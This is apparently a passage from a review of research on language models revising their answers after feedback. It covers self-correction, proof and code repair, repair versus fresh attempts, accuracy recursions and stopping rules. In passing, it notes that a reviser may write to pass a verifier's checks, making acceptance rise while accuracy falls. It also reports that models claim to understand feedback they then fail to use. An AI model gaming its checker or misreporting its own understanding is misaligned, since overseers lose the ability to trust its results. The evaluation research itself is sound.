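H = − Σ P(C) × log P(C)

If all 50 responses about Mary's clients gave 500, H would be 0. If the probability were split equally between 500 and 250, H would be about 0.69. The researchers compared H with the share of initially wrong answers that the feedback fixed:

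(final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy)

This share rose from almost zero at the lowest entropy to between 0.4 and 0.8 at higher entropy. Accordingly, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues name confidence as a predictor of resistance in the abstract of the published conference paper, but in the abstract of a preprint version they list overconfidence among the causes they ruled out.

The finding is useful for prediction but explains less than it seems to, because the prompt for the 50 responses included the previous answer and the feedback on it. If the solver keeps giving the same wrong answer after reading the correction, its entropy is low because it has not used the feedback, so entropy partly measures the failure it is supposed to explain.

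The researchers also asked the solvers whether they understood the feedback and whether they would update their view of the problem. The solvers answered yes to each question more than 95% of the time, but often failed to make the correction. A model's statement that it understands feedback is therefore poor evidence that it will fix the error.

### Complete and exact error reports

In *Feedback Friction*, a language model wrote the explanations, so some of them were wrong or missed the main error. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoided this problem by using tasks that a program can check completely. The model must write a text that meets stated constraints. After each draft, a program lists every constraint the text still violates, and it also determines whether the final text succeeds.

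The tasks belong to three families. Exact-length tasks require a set number of words and certain phrases, and the program reports how many words to add or delete. Lexical tasks require particular words, sometimes in particular positions. Compositional tasks require a set number of sentences and also forbid certain words or limit sentence length. Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave 19 models 480 tasks from each family and allowed up to eight revisions per task. The table shows the share of tasks that some of these models completed.

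| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.5% | 58.8% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

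The two best models almost always succeeded, so some language models can use exact feedback. Among the others, larger models did not reliably do better. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did much better than Qwen3 32B.

These experiments test writing to a specification and involve no mathematical reasoning. When the program reports that a text is eight words too long, the feedback specifies exactly what to change and by how much, but a correct criticism of a proof may leave most of the repair to be worked out. The 99% scores therefore don't show that the same models would repair nearly every flawed proof, though the low scores show that a model can fail even when the required change is simple.

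A model could also score well here by writing better first drafts. To rule this out, the researchers gave different models the same drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 17.1%. Starting from Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 84.6% and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%, so the difference came from how the models revised.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the draft fixed and varied only the target length, to measure how the size of the edit depended on the size of the request. Each model had its own pattern, which reappeared on new texts. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in word count was zero for every request tested between deleting 10 words and adding 20. Repeating the correct instruction to that model in a feedback loop would therefore have little effect,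 at least for small corrections.

### Repeated outputs as a sign of failure

Most of the failed runs contained at least one draft identical, character for character, to an earlier one. Jiang, Liu and colleagues found such repeats in 84.8% of the failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of the failed lexical runs and 90.2% of the failed compositional runs. The model often ended a run by repeating one draft, and in 55.4% of the exact-length failures the last three drafts were the same. Other runs ended with the model cycling through a few drafts.

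Repetition also helped to predict failure before a run was over. Among exact-length runs that were still unsuccessful after four revisions, those made up entirely of repeats had about one-twentieth the odds of succeeding in the next four as those without any (odds ratio 0.047, 95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.130). The researchers adjusted for the model, the remaining error and the progress so far. This is a correlation, but programmers can use repetition as a warning sign without a verifier, since they only need to compare two drafts.

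One possible cause is that the model copies the earlier drafts in its prompt. The researchers tested this by deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from runs that had begun to repeat, while keeping the current draft and its error report. In selected exact-length runs, this raised the chance of a new draft in the next round by 42.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.2 points for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose by only 10.8 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and by 5.0 points for GLM, to 8.3%.

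Deleting the history had inconsistent effects across nine other combinations of model and task, changing the chance of escaping from repetition by between −60.6 and +36.0 points. Final success changed much less in nearly all of them. This reset also leaves the faulty draft in the prompt, where a reviser can still copy from it, as models sometimes do with failed proofs.

### Program errors and reasoning models

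Feedback from running code lies between an exact list of violations and a critic's opinion. A failed test proves that the program is wrong, but the programmer still has to find out why. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, with two models without long reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, on the 32 problems from the programming site LeetCode that the models had most often failed. Each model had up to ten attempts, in both Python and Java, and saw all its earlier programs and the resulting error messages.

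The reasoning models kept solving more problems over successive rounds, while the other two models often levelled off after the first or second. At the best settings, DeepSeek-R1 solved 68.8% of the problems within ten attempts, although it had solved none of them in the original single-attempt test.

That comparison exaggerates the value of the feedback. Zhang and Kothari chose the problems because the models had failed them, so a second attempt would probably have solved some even without feedback. They did not run ten independent attempts without feedback as a baseline. The difference between the two kinds of model is more informative, because all four models were given the same problems and the same number of attempts.

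Zhang and Kothari also counted how often the next version of a program passed more tests than the last. When a Python program had given a wrong output, DeepSeek-R1 improved it 60.0% of the time and o4-mini 52.3%, compared with 28.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 23.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Programs that ran too slowly were harder to improve. Across both languages, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 each improved them only about 20% of the time.

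Zhang and Kothari attribute the low rate for slow programs to the need to restructure the algorithm. The feedback may be another reason. After a wrong output, it included the failed test, the expected result and the model's own result, but after a timeout it included only a statement that the program was too slow and an instruction to make the algorithm more efficient.

Given the test result, o4-mini solved one problem in three attempts. Its first program returned 122 instead of 118 because it considered too few candidate solutions, and the model widened the search after each failed test. On a problem about paths in a tree, DeepSeek-R1 received the timeout message after each of its ten attempts. Its first program contained a loop that could run along the whole path at every step of the search, and the message did not identify that loop. Nine of the ten versions passed 99.56% of the tests.

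## Experiments comparing repair with a fresh attempt

A repair loop is worth running only if it does better than fresh attempts on the same budget. Zhang and Kothari did not make this comparison.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with fresh attempts at writing code. In the repair loop, a model wrote one or more programs, ran them on the task's tests, explained why each failing program had failed, and wrote repaired versions. In the baseline, the model wrote the same total number of programs independently. Each method succeeded on a task if any of its programs passed every test.

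On APPS, a set of programming problems, whether repair helped GPT-4 depended on the balance between first drafts and repairs. Ten first drafts with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. Two first drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 independent programs. More drafts make it more likely that at least one is close to a correct program. Across models and problem sets, the gains from repair were often small and sometimes zero.

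Olausson and colleagues attributed this to poor explanations. On 40 failing programs, GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with explanations by human programmers. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the humans' 80. But poor feedback can't be the whole problem, since the solvers in *Feedback Friction* often failed to use good explanations.

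### The cost of seeing a failed attempt

A repair prompt contains both the failed attempt and information about the failure. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested the two separately on small coding models, with up to eight retries per task. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of tasks when every retry was a fresh attempt. It solved 68.8%, about six points fewer, when it saw its failed program and a note that the program was wrong. Adding the test output left the rate at 68.8%. If the baseline had been no retries, this full feedback would have appeared to add 12.2 points.

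When the prompt contained a failed program, 33–68% of the models' retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% of fresh attempts. Verma calls this anchoring. The loss from anchoring shrank as first attempts got better, from 13.8 points for the weakest model to 1.9 for the strongest, which had 7 billion parameters. The 1.9-point difference was within noise.

Larger models might therefore lose nothing by repairing an answer instead of starting again. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven models with 8 billion parameters or more and concluded that repair does better relative to independent sampling as models become more capable. But the programming problems were easy, and some of the gains had little to do with reasoning. Repair raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's HumanEval score by 17.1 points, partly because the model's reasoning text had sometimes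 prevented the testing software from extracting its first program.

### Separating the failed proof from the error message

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran a more detailed version of this experiment on formal proofs and used Lean to check them. They tested two models on difficult problems from MiniF2F, a set of competition problems written in Lean. Qwen3.6-27B is a general-purpose model, which they ran with its long reasoning switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B specialises in Lean proofs.

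For each problem, they chose one failed proof by the same model. Depending on the condition, the prompt included that proof, Lean's error message, both or neither. In some conditions they replaced the proof or the message with one from another problem. The model wrote four new proofs in each condition, and the table counts the problems for which Lean accepted at least one. Every prompt asked for a correct, complete proof, and all except the first also mentioned an earlier failure.

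| Added to the prompt | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (simple retry) | 45 | 34 |
| Notice of failure only | 33 | 35 |
| Failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Failed proof and another problem's message | 27 | 12 |
| Error message only | 41 | 30 |
| Another problem's message only | 47 | 32 |
| Another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

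When the failed proof was in the prompt, adding its error message raised the number of problems Qwen solved from 18 to 40. A message of similar type and length from another problem raised it only to 27, so the content of the message mattered. But the failed proof had lowered the number so much that the correct message only brought it back to roughly the level of a simple retry. The remaining gap of five problems is within noise (−3.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8.4 to +2.4). Counting individual proofs instead of problems, the two conditions are almost equal, at 106 and 110 successes out of 668.

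DeepSeek-Prover did not get this benefit. It solved 12 problems when given the failed proof and its message, compared with 34 when it simply retried, a difference of −16.1 points (−22.6 to −10.2). Without the failed proof, the correct message was no better than a wrong one for either model.

Another theorem's failed proof did little or no harm, so long or faulty text in the prompt does not explain the damage. When shown its own failed proof, Qwen reproduced it exactly, apart from spacing and comments, in 16.6% of attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. These rates fell to 0.6% and 1.6% when the prompt contained another theorem's proof instead. Copying a rejected proof wastes an attempt, but Li and Li do not claim that copying accounts for the whole loss.

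Much of Qwen's result comes from outdated syntax. In 50 of the 167 problems, Qwen had written its failed proof in Lean 3 syntax, which the current version, Lean 4, rejects. On these 50, adding the failed proof cut the number solved from 21 to 8, and adding the error message raised it to 25. On the other 117, the numbers were 12, 10 and 15, and these differences are too small to distinguish from noise. The error message may have helped mainly by showing Qwen that it was using the wrong version of Lean.

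DeepSeek-Prover had a related difficulty. On 18 problems, the error message reported an unknown name, and every one of these names had been valid in an older version of Lean's mathematical library. The messages did not give the new names. In one example, the model was told that `add_right_neg` was unknown and used it again. A model that knew the current library might have benefited more from the same messages.

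### Sixty-four attempts and equal token budgets

Li and Li also ran full repair loops of up to 64 attempts. They added each new failure to the prompt and removed the oldest ones when the prompt became too long. They used 11 problems per model and ran each loop ten times per problem. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded and, in brackets, the difference from fresh attempts in percentage points, with its 95% interval.

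| Kept from earlier attempts | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% (−40.1; −62.2 to −17.0) | 24.5% (−50.7; −67.6 to −33.6) |
| Failed proofs and error messages | 44.5% (−18.3; −41.8 to +5.3) | 24.5% (−50.7; −66.4 to −34.5) |
| Error messages only | 63.6% (+0.8; −13.2 to +16.4) | 67.3% (−8.0; −26.2 to +6.5) |

Error messages again helped Qwen when it could see its failed proofs, by 21.8 points (10.9 to 32.7). Lean 3 syntax accounted for under 1% of the failures in these loops, so the messages must have helped with other errors too. With only 11 problems, the interval for Qwen's full repair loop still includes a small advantage over fresh attempts, but DeepSeek-Prover's result is clearly negative.

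Qwen's repair loop was slightly ahead at first, succeeding in 25.5% of runs after four attempts, compared with 23.8% for fresh attempts. After 16 attempts it had fallen behind, with 36.4% compared with 45.6%. By then the loop was often repeating earlier proofs. Over the whole experiment, 65.7% of its attempts were exact repeats, while the loop that kept only error messages produced none. Limiting the loop to three or four rounds would have avoided most of the loss.

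Comparing equal numbers of attempts favours repair, because it ignores the extra tokens repair uses to read a long history. An average repair attempt by Qwen used 9,144 input tokens and 1,640 output tokens, compared with 115 and 2,696 for a fresh attempt. With 200,000 tokens per run, counting both input and output, repair trailed fresh attempts by 25.9 points on Qwen (−50.4 to −2.4) and by 73.5 points on DeepSeek-Prover (−89.8 to −53.5). A second statistical test did not confirm the difference on Qwen.

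Counting only output tokens favours repair most. On that count, Qwen's repair loop was level with fresh attempts at 20,000 tokens (−0.4 points; −19.2 to +17.7), but DeepSeek-Prover's still trailed by 28.2 points at 5,000 tokens. In practice, the comparison depends on the price of input tokens. If an input token cost a fifth as much as an output token, a repair attempt would cost about 28% more than a fresh one for Qwen and five times as much for DeepSeek-Prover.

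Guided retries can still outperform fresh attempts at equal token budgets. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested models that write programs to control robots. Guided retries recovered 85.3% of failures within five attempts, compared with 68.3% for fresh attempts. Under fixed token limits, they led by about 15 points. But a fixed template of advice did about as well as guidance chosen for the failure, so the gain seems to have come from better general instructions.

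### Keeping only the steps that passed

In Li and Li's experiments, the model saw the whole failed proof and wrote a new one from the beginning. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses step-level repair with a sound checker. It first samples five complete proofs. If Lean rejects all five, the system keeps the Lean-confirmed steps before each error and records what remains to be proved. A language model then writes six ways to finish from one of these points, and the process repeats up to ten times.

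One problem asks for a proof that if a number n above 10 is both a square and a cube, then it is at least 64. All five samples from Claude Haiku 5.5 assumed that n was below 64 and then failed at the same step, where they had to show that the cube root of n was below 4. VERITAS kept the earlier steps, including the proof that the square root was below 8. From there, the model proved the missing bound by a different argument and completed the proof. More independent samples might have kept failing at that step.

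With five samples, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 175 of the 244 MiniF2F test problems and GPT-6 Luna solved 149. The search raised these totals to 212 and 202. Of the additional proofs, 16 of Haiku's 37 and 23 of Luna's 53 continued from steps that Lean had already accepted. For 10 of Haiku's and 17 of Luna's, the system reread nearly finished proofs that had been rejected and completed them with Lean's standard automated tactics, without a new call to a language model. The two groups overlap slightly.

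These gains do not show that keeping accepted steps beats restarting. When Acharya and colleagues removed the stored partial proofs, the system solved two fewer problems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and two more with GPT-6 Luna. Keeping them mainly saved money, about 10% of the search's cost. The search cost about four times as much per unsolved problem as the initial five samples had cost per problem, so a fair baseline would be roughly 20 more independent samples, which the researchers did not run. They tested up to 30 more whole proofs guided by the model's written reflections on its failures. This method solved fewer problems (205 and 186) than the search and cost two to three times as much.

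VERITAS also shows its model up to eight rejected attempts, with the failing line and Lean's message for each. With the attempts and messages hidden, the model solved four or five fewer problems, so seeing failures is not always harmful. The prompt includes instructions to avoid repeating the rejected attempts and to propose several different approaches, which may reduce copying. When Lean reports an unknown name, the system also looks up similar names that exist, information that DeepSeek-Prover lacked.

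Deleting the faulty part does not always stop a model from writing it again. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, used failed tests to find the suspect lines of a program, deleted them, and had a model fill the gap. The model wrote exactly the same lines in 48.9% of these edits. Only 4.3% of the edits produced a working program, compared with 10.1% of fresh attempts. Sixteen edits per problem used slightly less compute than one fresh attempt but solved only 6.8% of the problems. The method kept the code after the gap, which had been written to fit the faulty lines. Step-level repair removes this influence by deleting the later steps too.

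In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for teams of agents working on web tasks. They replayed each failed run up to a suspect step, described the problem there, and let the agents continue. This repaired 20.15% of 536 failures in one try, while up to three complete reruns repaired at most 6.9%. However, the reruns were weak fresh attempts. The sampling temperature was zero, which makes a model choose its most likely output and leaves little variety between reruns, and about two-thirds of the unguided reruns reproduced the original failure.

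A simple calculation shows when keeping the beginning should pay. Let a be the chance that a fresh attempt produces a sound beginning, g the chance that the kept beginning is sound, and s the chance of finishing from a sound beginning. If finishing costs a share c of a full attempt, continuing has an expected success per unit of cost of g × s / c, compared with a × s for a fresh attempt. Continuing is therefore better if

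g > a × c

If a fresh attempt produces a sound beginning half the time, and finishing from a kept beginning takes 60% of the compute of a full attempt (c = 0.6), the kept beginning needs to be sound only 30% of the time for repair to be as efficient. Step-level repair should do best when the early steps are hard to find and the error comes late. It has little advantage when the beginning is easy or the error comes early, and rereading a long history can make finishing take more compute than a fresh attempt (c above 1). StepCo's lead over best-of-10 is consistent with this.

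The calculation assumes that finishing is equally likely from any sound beginning. Lean can guarantee that the accepted steps are valid, but they may still leave a goal that is false or too hard to prove. VERITAS therefore has a language model estimate whether each partial proof can be finished, and drops those that look hopeless. Repeated failures from the same point also suggest that s is low there, even if every step so far is correct. A fresh attempt can then take another route.

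## Theory of how accuracy changes from round to round

Given a reviser's measured fix rate and damage rate, we can calculate the expected accuracy after any number of rounds. The calculation shows why a loop's accuracy can settle far below 100% and how much a fallible verifier can raise it. The examples in this section use invented rates except where a measurement is named.

### Revising every solution

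Suppose a share Q(t) of the solutions is right after t rounds, and the reviser then rewrites all of them. A right solution stays right with probability 1 − β, where β is the damage rate. A wrong one becomes right with probability α, the fix rate. The new share is

Q(t + 1) = Q(t) × (1 − β) + (1 − Q(t)) × α

Accuracy stops changing when the reviser spoils as many solutions as it fixes, so that Q × β = (1 − Q) × α. This happens at

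Q* = α / (α + β)

Subtracting Q* from both sides of the recursion shows that each round multiplies the distance to this limit by the same factor:

Q(t) − Q* = (1 − α − β)^t × (Q(0) − Q*)

If the reviser fixes 30% of wrong solutions and spoils 20% of correct ones each round (α = 0.3, β = 0.2), accuracy approaches 60%, and its distance from that limit halves every round. Accuracy that starts at 90% falls to 75% and then 67.5%, while accuracy that starts at 20% rises to 40% and then 50%. Accuracy that starts at 60% stays there, although the reviser still fixes 12 and spoils 12 of every 100 solutions each round. The starting accuracy doesn't affect the limit, so the advantage of a good first draft shrinks toward zero as the rounds continue.

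A fresh attempt ignores the old solution, so it has the same chance of being right whether the old one was right or wrong. This means α = 1 − β, so the factor is zero and accuracy reaches its limit in one round.

The same algebra gives the condition for one more round to help:

α > β × Q / (1 − Q)

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the multiplier Q / (1 − Q) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a reviser that damages more than about 5.3% of right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. Zhang measured a fix rate of 27% and a damage rate of 2.5% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K. These rates put the model's accuracy limit at 91.5%, just below the 92.5% it started with.

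Accuracy before and after a round isn't enough to calculate the rates at which a model fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich shows that the model could have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record which answers changed.

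### Predicting five rounds from one

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this recursion for models that revise their own answers in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Their confidence level, CL, is the chance of keeping a right answer (1 − β), and their critique score, CS, is the fix rate (α here). They use α for CL − CS, which is 1 − α − β in the notation used here. Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by this factor. If the first answers are accurate enough to start above the limit, accuracy falls towards it, so the limit is not always an upper bound, although the paper calls it one. This happened in the paper's own test of Llama3-8B on GSM8K with the revision prompt "Are you sure?"

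To test the recursion, they measured the starting accuracy and the two rates in a single round, calculated the rest of the curve, and compared it with the accuracy measured over five rounds. They used eight models and eight datasets, but not every combination. The predicted and measured curves are close in their plots, but they report no figure for the error. With Llama3-8B, CL and CS hardly changed over the rounds, and accuracy approached the same value from every starting accuracy the researchers set, from 0% to 100%.

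The experiment suited the recursion because the reviser saw only the latest answer. Yang and colleagues leave external feedback and further tests on multi-step reasoning to later work.

In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the predicted limit with the accuracy that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached on five mathematics benchmarks. The average error was 2.88 percentage points. It was at most 0.1 points on three of the benchmarks, so it must have averaged about seven points on the other two.

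Some of this agreement may be automatic. Once accuracy has levelled off, the model fixes about as many answers as it damages, so rates counted over those rounds give a limit close to the observed accuracy, whatever causes the changes. Wang and colleagues also tried to predict separate rates for each question, but the estimates were too unstable to use, so they used averages for each dataset instead.

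### A verifier that ends the loop

Most repair loops revise only the solutions that the verifier rejects. Let R be the chance that the loop ends with a right answer if the current solution is right, and W the same chance if the current solution is wrong. With a false acceptance rate ρ0 and a false rejection rate ρ1,

R = (1 − ρ1) + ρ1 × [(1 − β) × R + β × W]

W = (1 − ρ0) × [α × R + (1 − α) × W]

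In the first equation, the solution starts out correct, and the verifier either accepts it or sends it to the reviser, which may make it wrong. In the second, the solution starts out wrong and can become correct only if the verifier rejects it and the reviser then fixes it.

Take α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 again, with ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.1. The equations become R = 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.8R + 0.2W) and W = 0.8 × (0.3R + 0.7W), and their solution is R = 0.99 and W = 0.54. If 60% of first solutions are right, the final accuracy is

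0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.81

Revising every solution would have left accuracy at 60%, so the verifier adds 21 percentage points. But the loop runs until the verifier accepts a solution, so it has accepted every final answer, including the 19% that are wrong.

The later a solution is accepted, the less likely it is to be right. Out of 100 problems, the loop in this illustration accepts:

| Check | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share right |
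|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.0 | 8.0 | 87% |
| Second | 13.0 | 4.7 | 73% |
| Third | 6.1 | 2.7 | 69% |
| All later checks | 7.9 | 3.6 | 69% |
| Total | 81.0 | 19.0 | 81% |

The first check accepts most of the right solutions, so those still in the loop are mostly wrong. After one revision, only 38% of them are right. If the solver instead made a fresh attempt after each rejection, with the usual 60% chance of being right, the final accuracy would be 87%. Repair gives lower accuracy because its fix rate is half the success rate of a fresh attempt. This comparison may underrate repair on real problems, since the ones that reach a second attempt tend to be harder than average.

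If the verifier accepts and rejects at random, with ρ0 = ρ1 = 0.5, its discrimination J is zero. The equations then give R = 0.87 and W = 0.20, and accuracy is back at 60%. Such a verifier ends the loop regardless of whether the solution is right.

A sound checker has ρ0 = 0. As long as the fix rate is above zero, R and W are then both 1, so every accepted answer is right and the remaining failures are loops that never finish. If the checker also never rejects a right solution, accuracy after t rounds is

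1 − (1 − α)^t × (1 − Q(0))

which is 93% after five rounds in the example. Yang and colleagues found that measured curves followed this formula too, but they supplied the perfect verdicts from the answer key.

*The 4/δ Bound (2025)* also treats acceptance as a state that a loop never leaves, and uses this to calculate the expected number of steps before the loop ends. In the example with the 81% result, the loop takes an expected 1.85 checks. This number does not measure accuracy, since a verifier that accepts everything ends the loop after one check.

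The acceptance rate itself is a poor substitute for accuracy. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu and colleagues write the share of current solutions that the verifier accepts as

A = ρ0 + J × Q

They warn that acceptance can rise while accuracy falls. With constant error rates and J above zero, this can't happen on average, because A and Q move together. A lasting divergence therefore means the verifier's error rates have changed, which can happen when the reviser writes to pass the verifier's checks.

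### The value of locating an error

The fix rate depends partly on where the rewrite begins. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, given that the earlier steps are right. Rewriting the whole solution succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. If the first error is at step 7 and the verifier locates it correctly, the model keeps the first six steps and rewrites the last four, which succeeds with probability 0.9^4, or 66%.

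Now suppose that every mislocation leaves the error in the part that the loop keeps, so that the rewrite can't succeed. If the verifier locates the error correctly with probability ℓ, repair beats a restart when

ℓ × 0.9^4 > 0.9^10, or ℓ > 0.9^6 ≈ 0.53

For repair to beat a restart when the error is at step 7, the verifier has to be right more than about 53% of the time. The threshold falls as the number of sound steps before the error grows. It is 90% for an error at step 2, where a restart would lose only one good step, and 39% for an error at step 10. If step 7 were especially difficult, repair and restart would both be less likely to succeed, but in the same proportion, so the threshold would stay at 53% unless a restart could avoid that step.

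This threshold is for an equal number of attempts. For equal compute, it falls to 0.53 × 0.4, or about 21%, if compute is proportional to the number of steps written.

The assumption about mislocation also underestimates how often repair succeeds, because a verifier can flag a step that comes before the error. If the error is at step 7 and the verifier flags step 4, the loop discards three good steps but also removes the mistake. The rewrite then succeeds with probability 0.9^7, or 48%, compared with 35% for a restart. If the verifier flags step 7 in 40% of cases, step 4 in 30% and a step after the error in 30%, repair succeeds 41% of the time, which is still more often than a restart.

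Keeping the early steps also makes it less likely that a correct solution becomes wrong. If the verifier falsely rejects a correct solution at step 7, rewriting the last four steps makes it wrong with probability 34%, compared with 65% for a restart.

### Fix rates that fall and problems that differ

The weakest assumption is the constant fix rate. Wu and colleagues, who build a stopping rule on the recursion, treat constant rates only as a local approximation. In one of their settings, Qwen2.5-3B revised GSM8K solutions under normal conditions, fixing 42% of wrong solutions and damaging 2% of right ones in the first round. If these rates had stayed constant, accuracy would have risen from 74% to 94% after five rounds, but it reached only 87.5%. By the fifth round, the fix rate had fallen to 3%.

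In another setting, they deliberately corrupted the reviser's copy of each problem, for example by changing "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes". The first-round rates were α = 0.32 and β = 0.79, which give a limit of 29%, but accuracy had already fallen to 12% after three rounds. Forecasts based on the first-round rates were therefore too high in both settings, whereas the fit in Yang and colleagues' plots was close.

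The fix rate can fall even if the reviser's chance of fixing each individual problem stays the same. Suppose there are 100 wrong solutions, half with a fix rate of 60% per round and half with a fix rate of 2%, and ignore damage. The first round fixes 31 of them. By the fifth round, nearly all the easy ones are gone and the average fix rate is below 4%. Extrapolating from the first round would give 84 fixes after five rounds, but the actual number is 54. This would produce the kind of levelling off found in experiments with good feedback.

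Real problems differ this much. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studied program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one other first attempt at the same task had passed. The first revision produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. Between 38% and 49% of the runs that never recovered produced the same wrong program for ten attempts, so their fix rate was effectively zero.

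Fix rates also differ between models, and stronger models don't always have higher ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction (2026)*, a DeepSeek model's correction rate stopped at 20% after one round, while that of the weaker GPT-3.5 reached 68% by the third. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are in the set-up or logic, where a second look helps less. This is plausible, but a comparison of a few models can't rule out other differences between them as the cause.

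A change in the mix of problems can make a forecast of accuracy less reliable. Reitich tested this on arithmetic problems at five levels of nesting. Mistral solved each problem alone and then again with a worked solution from Llama 3.2. Average rates from two samples predicted accuracy on a third sample with the same mix to within 0.8 percentage points. When the sample being predicted contained problems from only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

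Reitich also added an operation in which Qwen 2.5 checked Mistral's second answer and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Multiplying the rates of the two operations assumes that only the correctness of the intermediate answer matters, not how the system reached it. With average rates, the predicted final accuracy was off by 12.1 points on systems of two equations and 10.7 points on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each kind of problem cut these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points. Much of the apparent effect of how the system reached the intermediate answer was therefore due to differences between problems.

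### Verdicts that repeat the same mistake

The equations for the verified loop also assume that each verdict is independent of earlier ones, given whether the solution is right. But a verifier that misreads a problem will probably misread it again in the next round. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated verdicts may be correlated.

Repeated errors on the same problems can lower accuracy substantially even if the average error rates stay the same. In the loop that reached 81%, the verifier had a false rejection rate of 10%. If it misreads a fixed tenth of the problems, it might reject every right solution to those problems but none to the others. The loop then reaches 82% on the other problems and 0% on the misread ones, or 74% overall. In the problem about Mary's clients, a verifier that misread "50 more" in every round would keep rejecting the right answer, 250, until the reviser gave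 a wrong answer that the verifier accepted.

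## Stopping rules and their guarantees

A repair loop should eventually stop because each round uses more computation and may turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the loop has a reliable score and keeps its best solution so far, it can discard bad revisions, so computation is the only reason to stop. If the verifier makes mistakes, a loop that runs too long can return something worse than the first draft.

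### Stopping when the score is reliable

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked out when to stop if the score can be trusted. Their models wrote programs, and each program got a score x between 0 and 1. A program that failed its tests scored 0, and the others scored higher the less time and memory they used. The loop kept the best program, so x could never fall. If a full score is worth v and a round costs c, another round pays as long as

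v × (expected rise in x) > c

If a full score is worth $1 and a round costs one cent, the loop should continue while the expected gain in score from one more round exceeds 0.01. Hammar and colleagues prove that the best policy uses the same threshold for x in every round, provided that higher scores leave less to gain. The policy only has to consider the next round, because the score can't fall, so once one more round isn't worth its cost, no later round will be.

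Hammar and colleagues fitted the expected gains on 50 programming tasks and tested the threshold on 50 others, with three commercial models and up to ten rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew at a steady rate. The threshold gave the best balance of quality and cost for all three models and all four values of v tested. No fixed number of rounds was best in every case, since a higher v justified more rounds. The proof treats the shrinking gains as exact, although they estimated them from a fitted curve. It also assumes the score is correct, so a faulty program that passes its tests counts as a success.

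### Simple rules with a fallible verifier

In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu and colleagues compared several simple rules on 500 GSM8K problems. They again corrupted the reviser's copy of each problem, which makes repair harmful, but gave the verifier the original. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, was the solver, reviser and verifier. As the verifier, it judged each solution eight times, and the rules used these votes.

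| Stopping rule | Final accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| One round | 24.6% | 1 |
| Five rounds | 11.6% | 5 |
| At least 85% of votes accept | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| A majority of votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |

Revising for a fixed number of rounds does the most damage here because this reviser also revises correct solutions and makes most of them wrong.

Requiring 85% of the votes means at least seven out of eight. The verifier accepted correct solutions in 82% of individual votes, so if the votes were independent, only about 57% of correct solutions would get seven or more. The strict rule would then send over 40% of correct first drafts to a reviser that usually makes them wrong.

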